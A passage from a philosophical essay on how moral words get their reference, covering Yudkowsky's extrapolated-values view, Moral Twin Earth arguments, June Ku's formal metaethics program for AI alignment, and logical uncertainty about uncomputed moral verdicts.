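The remaining proposal is that an individual speaker's moral words refer to a function that extrapolates from her present desires and returns the content of the resulting idealized desires. Chappell interprets Yudkowsky this way, and Ord's exchange with Yudkowsky is mostly about whether Yudkowsky is committed to this view.

Ord used Q_P to mean the fixed question that a person P asks when she wonders what she should do, and he asked how Q_P is generated. If it comes from what P would want after hearing the best arguments, does it have to be defined relative to a particular time? When P's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she mistaken at one of the two times?

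Yudkowsky replied that "generated" could mean three things, and he answered each. If the question is what caused Q_P, the answer is evolution and cultural history. If it is how an AI could learn Q_P, the AI could examine P's brain. If it is how P would justify a particular guess about what is good, P would appeal to Q_P itself. Ord said he was instead asking what a given person's Q_P is.

Ord imagined Mary, who currently values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no other arguments would lead her to value anything else. Ord asked whether her question is "What maximizes Mary's pleasure?", "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?", or something different. By his summary of Yudkowsky's position, it would be the one about the sum, since that is what she would want if she knew all the relevant arguments. Ord also asked whether it matters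 if Mary is open to changing her values or strongly opposed to it.

According to Yudkowsky, Mary's present question includes both "What maximizes Mary's pleasure?" and her responsiveness to arguments that would change her mind. Extrapolating from this question gives what he calls EV_Q_Mary, which may well be "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?" He says Mary's "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary because people ordinarily use the word in a way that accounts for how they would respond to moral arguments.

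Suppose that Mary has a bottle of wine. If she drinks it alone, she gets 10 units of pleasure. If she shares it with three friends, each of the four gets 4 units, for a total of 16. Drinking alone is better judged by her own pleasure, but sharing is better judged by the total. On Yudkowsky's answer, Mary should share the wine today, before she has heard any of the arguments. If she says that she should drink it alone, she is mistaken, even though she has reported her present values correctly.

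Ord's summary implies the same answer, although Yudkowsky had rejected it as an account of what "should" means. The rule F could still be something close to that summary, because F only has to explain why Mary's word "should" concerns everyone's pleasure and not just hers.

Mary's ignorance is also hard to classify. If "should" refers to the function that adds up everyone's pleasure, she has identification uncertainty, because she doesn't know which function her word refers to. But she could resolve it by thinking through arguments her brain is already disposed to accept, which looks more like finishing a calculation. If we took the moral function to be her present question, including her responses to arguments, the same ignorance would be output uncertainty. So how much of a doubt is about identification depends partly on whether we put the extrapolation inside F or M.

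The rule is harder to apply to people whose values are less orderly than Mary's. Ord imagined a person whose first set of values approves of her second, and whose second approves of her third, although the first does not approve of the third. This raises the question of whether two good changes can add up to a bad one. Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress," and added that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. Ord also asked about people who resist change. Yudkowsky thought that someone could reject a drug that would alter her values, but that responding to factual arguments is always valid.

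He admitted that people's incoherence poses a harder problem. People aren't very coherent, so hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead someone to different values, and the rule would then return several functions for one speaker. His main idea for an AI was to run through all the orders and see how far the results agree. He also conceded that choosing one method of extrapolation over another is itself a moral judgment.

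### Moral Twin Earth

Under all of these rules, people with different brains or a different history might use "right" for a different function. The American philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used this possibility in an argument, originally against Boyd, that they developed in a series of papers from the early 1990s. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post about the argument, gives a simple version of the kind of rule they had in mind, in which "right" refers to whatever property regulates our praise and blame. If we tend to praise acts because they maximize happiness, "right" refers to maximizing happiness.

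Moral Twin Earth is an imagined planet much like our own. Its people use the words "good" and "right" to recommend actions and to direct praise and blame, as we do. In the version in *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord, 1997), our use of "right" is regulated by whether an act maximizes overall pleasure, and theirs by whether it conforms to certain socially accepted rules. We say that breaking a particular rule would be right because more people would be happy, and they say that it would not be right.

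If Boyd's rule is correct, the two populations refer to different properties, so they don't contradict each other. Both statements can be true, just as "water is H2O" and the Twin Earth sentence "water is XYZ" can both be true in Putnam's story. Once chemists explain the difference between the two uses of "water", no disagreement remains. But most people who consider the moral case feel that the two populations really disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the property regulating a moral word is not what the word refers to.

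In a 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons imagine humans and Martians who learn each other's languages, trade and live together. After ideal reflection, the humans would all accept a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences, while the Martians would all accept one based on duties. Horgan and Timmons think it obvious that each race would regard the other as having moral concepts and would argue with it about morals. They call a theory of meaning chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's standards that a real disagreement would count as a misunderstanding.

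Horgan and Timmons also discuss a real disagreement, which Hilary Putnam described, between Putnam and a colleague they identify as the philosopher Robert Nozick. The colleague thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible, even if poor children grew up illiterate as a result. Putnam thought that this gave far too much weight to the right to property. Both men had considered their positions carefully and knew the relevant facts. If different standards regulate their use of "impermissible", Boyd's rule implies that two colleagues speaking the same language were talking past each other.

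The fixed-computation view faces the same objection, because it too uses facts about the people who use a moral word to determine which function the word refers to. On this view, the Martians' moral words refer to a different function from ours, just as the bug-eyed monster's word refers to a different function from Fred's. Once both sides know what the two functions return, they have nothing left to disagree about. Yudkowsky accepts this result for a paperclip maximizer, which he places outside the "frame of moral reference" that we share with the ancient Greeks. The Martians are a more awkward case, because they have institutions and arguments like ours, yet by stipulation no argument would bring them to our conclusions.

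Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, also thinks that the problem extends well beyond Boyd's theory. Sean Holland applied the argument to response-dependent theories, which define value by the responses that things produce in suitable people, as we might define red by how things look to normal observers. The idealized-desires rule resembles these theories. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, thinks that Holland's version succeeds only against theories that define moral value directly by people's responses. He argues that the objection doesn't apply if we use those responses to define simpler notions, such as harm and benefit, and then build a moral theory from these notions.

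### Replies to the argument

Sayre-McCord accepts the intuition that we and the Twin Earthers disagree, but thinks Horgan and Timmons draw the wrong conclusion from it. Any collection of samples belongs to many kinds at once. The liquid people call "water" belongs to the kind H2O and to the kind "liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit". "Water" refers to H2O because users of the word defer to science about which kind matters. With "good", he says, we defer to moral theory. Pleasure and socially accepted rules may be different natural kinds and still be instances of one moral kind, much as two very different institutions can both be just. If so, their "good" refers to the same thing as ours.

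He adds that our intuitions about the case vary with our moral theories. He expects someone who really thinks that goodness is nothing but pleasure to be willing to say that a population whose word "good" responds to something else means something else by it. People who find this hard to accept tend to find hedonism hard to accept too. The prediction is plausible, but his evidence is his own impression of how people react, not a survey.

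Sayre-McCord's reply preserves the disagreement by adding the best moral theory to the inputs of F. This makes the rule much less useful to Nadia, who hoped to use facts about brains and usage to find out which function "right" refers to. She now has to know which kinds are morally important before she can apply the rule. On his account, nobody could settle identification uncertainty by scanning brains, however good the scanner.

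David Merli offers three replies in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002). He argues that Horgan and Timmons do not describe their example fully, and that it loses its intuitive force once the details are filled in. He also argues that if we take their stipulations seriously, we have reason to revise our initial judgment that the two populations mean the same thing. Finally, he suggests that the conflict may lie in the last "ought" before action, which a person uses to settle what to do. If this "ought" expresses a decision rather than describing a property, we and the Twin Earthers can be in conflict even if our moral words refer to different things.

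Merli's last suggestion would suit the fixed-computation view best. If we must run a hospital with the Martians, we cannot both have our way, and this conflict is real whatever our words refer to. Sayre-McCord similarly thinks that we would be in conflict with a community that used "good" without responding to goodness at all. He thinks the conflict would be one of attitude, because we think its members should care about goodness, and they don't. The drawback is that a Martian who says "No, that isn't right" is not denying what we said.

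A defender of Boyd could also look for a more general property that both populations share, such as meeting important needs. Both words might refer to that property, and the two theories would then be rival opinions about it. This restores the disagreement, but "meeting important needs" is too vague to settle most of the cases people argue about, including Nadia's.

Jorn Sonderholm argued in a 2013 article that our intuitions about the thought experiment are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defend these intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. They had already said in their 1996 paper that such intuitions are fallible evidence about meaning, much as a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical is evidence for a linguist. If so, Moral Twin Earth is strong evidence against a rule that makes reference depend on a population's standards, but it doesn't refute one.

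### A rule written as a program

Boyd, Jackson and Yudkowsky all describe their rules in prose, and it is hard to tell exactly what the rules would return. June Ku has tried to write such a rule as computer code. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku sets out a goal for an AI that would work out people's values from their brains. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. A later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, explains the steps in plainer language.

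**Matching the brain.** The program looks for a decision algorithm, which is a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and decisions, where the causal model has only physical states. It needs a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm, and the translation has to pass a test. We can let the brain run and translate the result, or translate first and let the algorithm run. Both routes must always end in the same place:

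translate(next brain state) = next algorithm state(translate(brain state))

Many algorithms could pass this test, including some that just list everything the brain does. The program favours algorithms that compress the brain's behaviour. For example, "she wants to win and knows the rules" is a much shorter description of a chess player than a list of the moves she would make in every position. The program also favours algorithms that have coherent beliefs, choose sensible means to their ends and explain as much of the brain as possible. Philosophers call this "charity" because it means interpreting people as reasonable where possible.

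So far the algorithm only manipulates symbols, so its states still need content. Ku starts from the claim that sense data, such as a patch of red in someone's visual field, refer to their own occurrence. More complicated thoughts get their content by combining simpler ones through logic and causation. For example, the thought "whatever is causing this patch of red" can be about a tomato.

**Extrapolating the values.** People decide what to do, and they also make higher-order decisions about what to value and how to decide. The program simulates every way a person might continue from her present state. It gives more weight to continuations that are more likely, that better satisfy her own standards for making higher-order decisions, and that avoid distortion, which is Ku's term for any change of values that comes from something other than following those standards, such as noise, bias or mere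 association. The program combines the values of all these continuations into what Ku calls the person's rational utility function.

To combine people's values, the program first restates each person's in terms of events in the world so that it can compare them. It then uses a social welfare function to find something like their centre of gravity.

Ku's rule differs from asking which arguments would persuade someone. Suppose Mary has a higher-order standard against treating two pleasures differently without a reason. An argument that her pleasure is no more important than anyone else's would then change her values through that standard, and Ku's program would count the change. If she has no such standard, and the argument persuades her only because the speaker has a beautiful voice, the program treats the change as distortion and gives it little weight. So Ku's rule might return "everyone's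 pleasure" for the first Mary and "Mary's pleasure" for the second, even though the same speech would persuade both.

A reader of the outline asked how Ku could tell distortions from values, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that the definition depends only on whether a change came about by satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria, not on anyone's view of which tastes are biases. Ku doesn't expect all possible agents to have the same criteria, but does expect a large overlap among humans because of their shared evolutionary history.

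Another reader noticed that the social welfare function only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't rank a middling outcome against an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to extend people's utility functions to gambles. The result of the compromise also depended on how finely the program distinguished possible outcomes, and for this Ku had assumed that a correct list of the world's contents was available.

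Nobody can run the program. Ku knew of one step that can't be computed, finding the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, though an approximation could replace it. Ku thought the rest was computable in principle but might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. Automated tests covered about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones.

Ku's work shows how a reference-fixing rule might take in physical facts and return values without relying on anyone's moral opinion. But Ku made many design choices, such as how much weight to give compression or charity, how to combine a person's possible futures, and whose brains to include. Different choices would produce a different F, which might return a different moral function from the same brains. Ku gives philosophical reasons for these choices, and we have to find those reasons persuasive before we can use the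 output to determine what "right" refers to.

### Whether the word matters

Yudkowsky has objected to this framing. He says he cares about fairness, which he regards as a logical entity like the numbers, and not about the word "fair". Someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the sound "numbers" has just connected the sound to something else, and has not said anything false. When Chappell described how idealized desires might fix the reference of moral words, Yudkowsky thought it sounded good but asked whether Chappell could say it without talking about reference. He would rather ask how our brains came to reflect numbers, or how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

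He has a point. Nadia is worried about her father, not English, and she would have the same problem if she spoke Finnish. If everyone started using "right" to mean "purple", that would not change whether she should move him into a home.

But the question remains without the word. Suppose Yudkowsky had two printed functions that differed only on whether promises to the dead count. Both are logical entities, and he could not tell which of them is the morality he cares about just by saying that he cares about morality itself. Some fact about him has to connect his concern with one of the functions. In his own terms, the question is which function his brain reflects, and any answer is a rule that maps facts about a brain to a function.

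Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants its AI model to have, uses moral words without specifying the function they refer to. The company intends words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever people normally mean by them, with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them. If ordinary moral talk refers to something definite, such as an objective truth or a natural kind, Anthropic means that. Anthropic allows that the truth may be more complicated, for example because ethics depends on culture or is partly indeterminate, and it does not try to resolve the matter. The constitution therefore identifies the moral function only by pointing to ordinary usage, much as someone can identify water by pointing at a lake without saying what water is made of.

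### Why nobody can be wholly ignorant of the function

With so many rules to choose from, someone might conclude that they have no idea what "right" refers to. Yudkowsky believed this about himself in 1999. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalls thinking that morality might require exterminating the human species. He hoped to build a superintelligence that would work out the answer.

He now thinks his position was inconsistent. He borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson: if someone believes that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds, then he has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. A person must have some true beliefs about a subject before he can have false ones about it. Someone who doesn't know anything about what is right, how to find out, or what would count as finding out might as well say that he doesn't know what is "wakalixes",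 a nonsense word.

The plan to build a superintelligence had the same fault. Yudkowsky quotes Marcello Herreshoff's remark that we only bother to run a program if we don't know its output but do know "an important fact about the output". For example, we might run a program to find an unknown digit of pi because we know that the program computes pi. If the young Yudkowsky knew nothing about morality, he had no reason to expect one program to compute it any more than another, or to prefer one way of choosing between programs.

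A person can sensibly say that she doesn't know what morality is but will know it when she sees it. She is then relying on something in her brain that would recognize it. Yudkowsky compares her to a scientist who would change his idea of evidence if he saw the proofs supporting Bayesian probability, which he has never heard of. He has no explicit notion of such proofs, but his brain is already disposed to find them convincing. Someone who rejects all her moral intuitions because evolution produced them also rejects whatever made her think evolution was a poor source of morality.

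One commenter on the essay thought it plausible that morality could be entirely unknown, at least for a short time. He also thought Yudkowsky had confused the complaint that a source of morality is arbitrary with the complaint that it is unknowable. A stone tablet inscribed with "Thou shalt murder" seems an arbitrary source of morality, but intuitions that come from our DNA may be just as arbitrary.

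The strength of Yudkowsky's argument depends on which rule fixes reference. If a speaker's own brain or her idealized desires determine what "right" refers to, then she already has the function, at least as dispositions to accept some arguments and reject others. The argument is weaker on a causal rule like Boyd's. Sayre-McCord points out that we could discover that Aristotle was nothing like we thought and still have been talking about him. Similarly, a man who learned the word "beaver" from trappers might refer to beavers even if he thought they were white and lived in deserts. On Boyd's rule, the knowledge can belong to other people, but somebody in the community must be getting something approximately right about the thing, or nothing would connect the word to it.

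Under either kind of rule, a completely ignorant person would have no reason to favour one function over another. But anyone who can rule out the wishes of Emperor Ming already knows something about what moral words refer to. The remaining functions may still give different answers about promises to the dead, or about whether Nadia should move her father.

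## How a fixed computation can have an unknown output

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda on AI safety, describes a closed box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a very long chain of ramps, levers and buckets. A ball goes in through one chute and comes out through one of two others. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't tell where the ball will come out. Even someone with the complete blueprint may not be able to tell, because the machine is too complicated to follow.

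The machine stands for the moral function, the ball for the case, and the exit for the verdict. A person without the blueprint doesn't know which function it is, and so has identification uncertainty. A person who has the blueprint but hasn't worked out where the ball will come out has output uncertainty. Standard probability theory leaves no room for output uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows which machine is in the box also knows where the ball will come out.

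### A short description of a very long calculation

Chappell's worry about disagreement depended on a similar assumption. Chappell thought that if Bob's word "wrong" refers to whatever Bob's moral function prohibits, we could assume the function prohibits abortion when Bob says it does. Yudkowsky replied that Bob has no direct access to what his function returns. He guessed that Chappell was imagining Bob's morality as a list of verdicts that included "abortion is wrong". Yudkowsky thinks of it instead as a compact specification that generates verdicts, and he compares it to a Turing machine.

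A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape one square at a time. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol on the square, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with six states and two symbols needs only 12 entries. Yudkowsky mentions one of this size that writes 4.640 × 10^1439 ones before it halts.

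Anyone could copy this table onto a postcard and carry out any one of the steps. But a computer that had performed a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 of them. Mathematicians had to derive the number of ones from regularities in what the machine does, rather than run it and count. So we may still be able to find the answer to a calculation that is too long to run, if it has a shortcut. Familiar moral rules such as "keep your promises" may be similar but less reliable shortcuts.

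Bob is worse off than someone with the postcard, because he doesn't have the table for his morality.

### Three obstacles to finding the output

The doctor with one ventilator and two patients does not know what the moral function returns because computing it takes too many steps. If 40 considerations can each be present or absent, and every combination needs separate treatment, her copy of the moral function covers about a trillion combinations. She has to work through only the part that applies to her case, but even that may take longer than her patients have, so a faster computer would help her.

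On Yudkowsky's view, the function also covers the arguments that would change a person's mind. She may need only a few minutes to hear one of these arguments and see that it is good, but finding it is hard because there are too many possibilities to search. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^4,000 strings of 1,000 words, almost all of them gibberish. Even if someone had collected the 20 best arguments, she could hear them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, and the order might affect her conclusion.

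Other people can help, since one of them may have written down an argument that she would never have found on her own. A good argument against her present verdict would show that it is wrong, but she can't conclude that it is right just because she hasn't found one.

A program run on a given input either halts eventually or runs forever, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine which for every program and every input. If such a program, H, existed, we could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when run on its own text. If H predicts that it would halt, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it would run forever, D halts. When we run D on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no such program can exist.

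Moral questions could have the same form. Suppose an act is right if no argument, however long, would overturn the verdict that it is right. A search through all possible arguments would eventually find an overturning argument if one existed. Otherwise, the search would never end, and we might have no way to discover that. Soares and Fallenstein mention a related limit in mathematics. Any consistent theory that includes the usual axioms for whole numbers, and whose axioms a program could list, can neither prove nor refute some statements.

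If morality is like this, "computation" is a loose name for it, because a computation in the strict sense finishes. Yudkowsky came to think that the word hadn't worked as he had hoped, though not for this reason, and suggested "idealized abstract dynamic" instead. But *The Meaning of Right* also describes two people's arguments as approximations to what they would believe if they knew all the facts and "had a million years to think about it". Nobody can hear infinitely many arguments in a million years, so a limit like that makes the search finite, though still far too large for anyone to carry out.

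### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

Yudkowsky lists several ways Bob could be wrong about what his own morality returns, to show that Bob and his opponent Sally can really disagree about abortion. In each case, a more careful Bob would have been unsure instead of mistaken.

Bob may believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. If they aren't, he has applied his moral function to a case that doesn't exist. Doubt about whether they are aware is situational uncertainty, which a fact about fetuses would settle. Yudkowsky says that correcting this mistake might change what Bob values as a means to other things, but not what he values for its own sake.

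Bob may also have decided what counts as a person while he was confused about consciousness. He talks about "the beginning of life" or "the human kind", but he wouldn't define a person in those terms if he fully understood consciousness. This mistake is harder to classify as an error about reference or about output. The rule he states is a false description of his moral function, so he has misidentified the function. But Yudkowsky attributes errors like this to not considering valid arguments that are hard to find. If the function already includes Bob's responses to those arguments, he has the right function but stopped calculating too early, so his error is about output. Part of what he lacks may also be an ordinary fact about how brains produce consciousness. As with Mary, the classification depends on whether we put the extrapolation in the reference-fixing rule or in the moral function.

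Bob might instead believe that the word of God determines moral truth, and that God prohibits abortion in the Bible. On the fixed-computation view, Bob's mistake is mainly that he misidentifies the function, because he thinks "right" refers to one that returns whatever God commands. Yudkowsky considers this mistake especially damaging because it leads Bob to adopt moral rules on many subjects that he wouldn't otherwise accept. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines "some great light in the sky" announcing that pain is better than happiness, and points out that obeying it would still be our own decision. A believer could reply that this assumes the fixed-computation view. If "right" does refer to what God commands, Bob has identified the function correctly and only has to find out what God commands.

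The lasting influence of an upbringing is the hardest case. Bob grew up as a Christian but now considers that an invalid influence on his judgement. It still affects how he weighs the considerations for and against abortion, without his noticing. He believes that the moral beliefs he now accepts prohibit abortion, but the prohibition is left over from his childhood.

If Bob is right about which influences belong to his morality, his case seems to be like the adding calculator with the loose wire. He has the right function and has made a performance error in calculating its output. Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to take Bob's word on which influences belong. Suppose Bob's upbringing also affects his views on euthanasia, embryo research and the treatment of the dying for decades. An observer might conclude that reverence for human life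 is part of Bob's moral function, and that Bob was wrong to disown it. If the observer is right, Bob has misidentified the function, and his verdict on abortion may be correct.

We could tell Bob about the influence and see what he does. Withdrawing his verdict, as he would withdraw an answer after noticing an arithmetic mistake, would suggest an error of calculation. Still thinking abortion is wrong, and deciding that he disowned his upbringing too quickly, would suggest an error of identification. But the test isn't decisive, because his upbringing may also affect how he reacts to the news. Under Ku's program, the influence would count as a distortion if Bob's own standards for forming values did not support it.

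### Probabilities for answers that are already fixed

Nadia gave probabilities to the results of calculations she hadn't finished. The result of a calculation is the same in every possible world, so her probability that the function returns "right" can't be the share of possible worlds in which it does.

If Nadia is 90% confident that candidate A returns "right" for moving her father, we can interpret this as meaning that she considers 90p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. We can also ask whether her confidence is well calibrated. If it is, about nine in ten of the predictions she makes with 90% confidence should be correct.

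Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such numbers, for a reason that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain with a digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, because in standard logic anything implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability say that if one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as probable:

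if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, she would have to be just as sure of its negation. Either way, she could never give φ a probability of 10%. A person with limited time needs a weaker rule, which requires her probabilities to respect an implication only once she has noticed it.

**Partial calculation.** Suppose the doctor's copy of the moral function weighs nine equally important considerations, each of which favours either Ahmed or Clara, and gives the ventilator to whichever patient has more of them. The numbers are invented. Before she starts, the doctor gives Ahmed a 50% chance. After she has worked out five considerations, four favour Ahmed and one favours Clara. Clara can now win only if all four of the others favour her. If the doctor treats each of these as an independent coin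 toss, the chance that Ahmed wins is

1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, or about 94%

If the next consideration favours Ahmed, he has won, and if it favours Clara, his chance falls to 7/8. The average of 1 and 7/8 is 15/16, which is the doctor's current credence, so she can't expect the next step to move it in a particular direction. If she did expect that, she should have changed her credence already.

Moral considerations may not simply add up. *The Meaning of Right* suggests that for any part of rightness we can imagine another that overrides it. For example, Yudkowsky judges that it would not be right to drag a child off the train tracks if this made everyone on Earth unable to love. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the remaining considerations overrides all the others, and that it would be equally likely to favour either patient. Her credence that the considerations favour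 Ahmed overall is then 0.8 × 15/16 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 85%.

The doctor may have finished the calculation for 20 earlier pairs of patients in which one patient led by four to one at this stage. If the leader won in only 16 of them, the doctor has reason to move her credence towards 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues justify the one-in-ten bet on a distant digit of pi in the same way. People also learn about rightness from patterns. In Yudkowsky's example, hunters who found that taking a waterskin was a good idea on their last three hunts conclude that it is probably a good idea on the next one.

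Comparing similar cases doesn't guard against an error that affects all of them. If Bob's upbringing has influenced his verdicts on 20 related questions, their agreement should not make him more confident about abortion.

**Known constraints.** The doctor knows that the function can't assign the single ventilator to both patients, so her probabilities for the two verdicts must not add up to more than 1. She can apply this constraint before working out either verdict. *The Meaning of Right* gives a more general one. If it is right to flip a switch that stops a train, then it is right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string, as long as the string and button have no other effects. Someone who is 80% confident that she should flip the switch but 50% confident that she should press the button has to change one of these numbers, even if she has no idea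 which is wrong.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can assign probabilities in an orderly way to statements it has not yet proved, at least for statements in a formal mathematical language. Their algorithm treats each statement as a share worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, and treats the share's price as the statement's probability. Roughly speaking, no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits from these prices. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and the algorithm learns many patterns well before it can prove the relevant statements. But they call their account "ultimately impractical", partly because the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.

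An unprovable statement can still have a probability above zero. If the shares paid out only when a statement was proved, their price would measure whether the statement is provable, not whether it is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the method avoids this by considering every assignment of true and false consistent with what the system has proved so far. The probabilities of a statement and its negation therefore add up to 1 even when neither can be proved.

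A forecast about a moral output is also harder to check than one about the 87,653rd digit of pi, which anyone with a computer can calculate. We have no completed moral calculation to check Nadia's 90% confidence against, so at best we can see whether her confident verdicts survive further argument.

### Whether unfinished calculation is ignorance about words

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that someone who seems not to know a mathematical truth actually doesn't know what some sentence expresses. If he is right, and the same is true of moral outputs, output uncertainty is a form of uncertainty about words.

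In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker starts from the idea that to say or think something is to divide the ways the world could be into those that fit and those that don't. "It is raining in Leeds" rules out every possible world in which Leeds is dry. "197 × 49 = 9,653" is true in every possible world, so it rules out none, and neither does any other mathematical truth. If what we believe is just a set of possible worlds, all mathematical truths have the same content. Soysal notes in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* that anyone who knows one mathematical truth then seems to know them all.

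Stalnaker doesn't want to give up possible worlds, because he thinks beliefs are states that explain what people do. To believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. So he needs to find a fact about the actual world that the ignorant person doesn't know.

Stalnaker's method is easiest to see with two old names for Venus, "Hesperus" for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. Since both names refer to Venus, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" couldn't have been false. But Stalnaker imagines a man called O'Leary who doesn't know this. For all O'Leary knows, he lives in a world where people call one heavenly body "Hesperus" and another "Phosphorus". In that world the sentence would express something false. When a friend tells O'Leary that Hesperus is Phosphorus, he learns that he doesn't live in such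 a world. That fact is partly about astronomy and partly about what the names refer to.

Stalnaker treats arithmetic similarly. According to Soysal, he would say that a woman who doesn't know that 5,801 is prime is ignorant of the fact that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a necessary truth. This is a fact about the actual world, because those marks could have meant something else.

The doctor's question is whether the sentence "In a case exactly like this one, it is right to give the ventilator to Ahmed" is true. The description of the case includes every relevant fact, and "right" refers to the same function in every possible world, so the sentence is either necessarily true or necessarily false. If Stalnaker's account applies here, the doctor doesn't know which because she hasn't ruled out worlds in which the word "right" refers to a function that favours Clara. Her uncertainty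 would then be identification uncertainty, and every q in a model like Nadia's would be 1 or 0, just as if we had identified each candidate by its complete list of verdicts.

This does describe some moral doubts well. The man who promised his father never to sell the family house knows what both candidates return. If someone told him which candidate "right" refers to, he would learn something, much as O'Leary does. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives everyday examples of ignorance about words. A man walking around in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius. He may still say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature, because he doesn't know the Fahrenheit scale.

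The standard objection is that people can understand every symbol in a calculation and still not know the answer. A girl who understands each symbol in "197 × 49" and knows how to multiply may not know that the answer is 9,653. *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) makes the objection with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two other whole numbers raised to that power. Many people understand that sentence without believing it. But the theorem is necessarily true, so there is no possible world in which the sentence has that meaning and is false. In Stalnaker's model, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so anyone who believes that the sentence has that meaning also believes that it is true.

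Stalnaker could reply, Soysal notes, that the girl may know that the sentence "'197 × 49 = 9,653' means that 197 × 49 = 9,653" is true without believing what it expresses. But this reply doesn't answer a version of the objection that Stalnaker himself raised. Suppose Ola knows that certain axioms are true and that certain rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. What she knows is about sentences, and it entails that every theorem she could derive is true, but she still doesn't know all the theorems.

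Stalnaker answers that Ola's beliefs are in fragments, which she uses for different tasks and hasn't put together. People do sometimes fail in this way. Someone stuck on a crossword may be unable to think of a six-letter word ending in "mt", but would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is one. Soysal objects that Ola can write all the axioms and rules on one sheet of paper, solely to prove a theorem, and still fail. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* also argues that Stalnaker's combined strategy fails, even if we grant that ignorance about words is plausible and that fragmentation is too, except in an extreme form.

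The objection is harder to avoid in chess, because chess needn't involve sentences. Schwarz describes making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. If someone explained the danger step by step, he would already know each step, such as where the opposing bishop could go. He calls this a problem "of access, not ignorance". He doesn't think fragmentation explains it well either, because a player may easily combine two or three facts but fail to combine seven or eight.

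Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, argues that Stalnaker's account is also open to a variant of Alonzo Church's objection from translation. A hypothetical Finnish doctor with the same two patients and the same moral function illustrates the general problem. If each doctor's doubt is about a sentence in her own language, the two doctors lack different pieces of information. Yet they seem to be stuck on the same question, and one calculation would answer it for both.

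Soysal defends a version of Stalnaker's view that changes what it takes to know something. In this version, the doubt is still about what a sentence expresses, but knowing the answer also requires having a procedure that reliably produces it within some limit on time and effort. Ola has all the information she needs about the axioms but lacks a procedure that would find the theorem soon enough.

If we accept this repair, we can say the doctor's doubt is about the word "right" and still distinguish it from the doubt of the man with the house. He could learn which function the word refers to from facts about brains and usage. The doctor already has that function in print, and even a linguist who had studied every use of "right" in English would have to run it before he could tell her who should get the ventilator.

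## Telling a different computation from a mistaken calculation

The doctor with the printed function could run it to check a verdict, but nobody can do that for Bob. When he says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, their words don't show whether they share a moral function. If they do, at least one of them is mistaken about what it returns, but if they have different functions, each may be right about their own.

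Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which Bob and Sally discuss this problem, though he admits that most people don't think this way when they argue. Sally asks whether Bob thinks most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong, and he says yes. She thinks most people would agree with her instead if they knew what she knows and had heard the same arguments. Bob concludes that they have a real moral disagreement. Sally replies that this doesn't follow, because neither of them can introspect on everything they mean by "right", so they may only believe that they mean the same thing. Bob answers that their functions needn't be identical, since a match to the third decimal place should be enough to give the same answer about abortion. They agree to treat it as one question until they find evidence otherwise. Bob adds that if they turned out to differ as deeply as a person and a paperclip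 maximizer, they would both have been wrong to think they disagreed.

Yudkowsky recommends presuming that human beings in general share a moral frame of reference. He thinks even a psychopath shares it if, with full information, the psychopath would take a pill that cured his psychopathy. This is sensible advice for people who want to keep talking, but Bob and Sally could follow it and still have different functions. It also leaves open what would make the presumption true.

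### Enamuh and the faulty calculator

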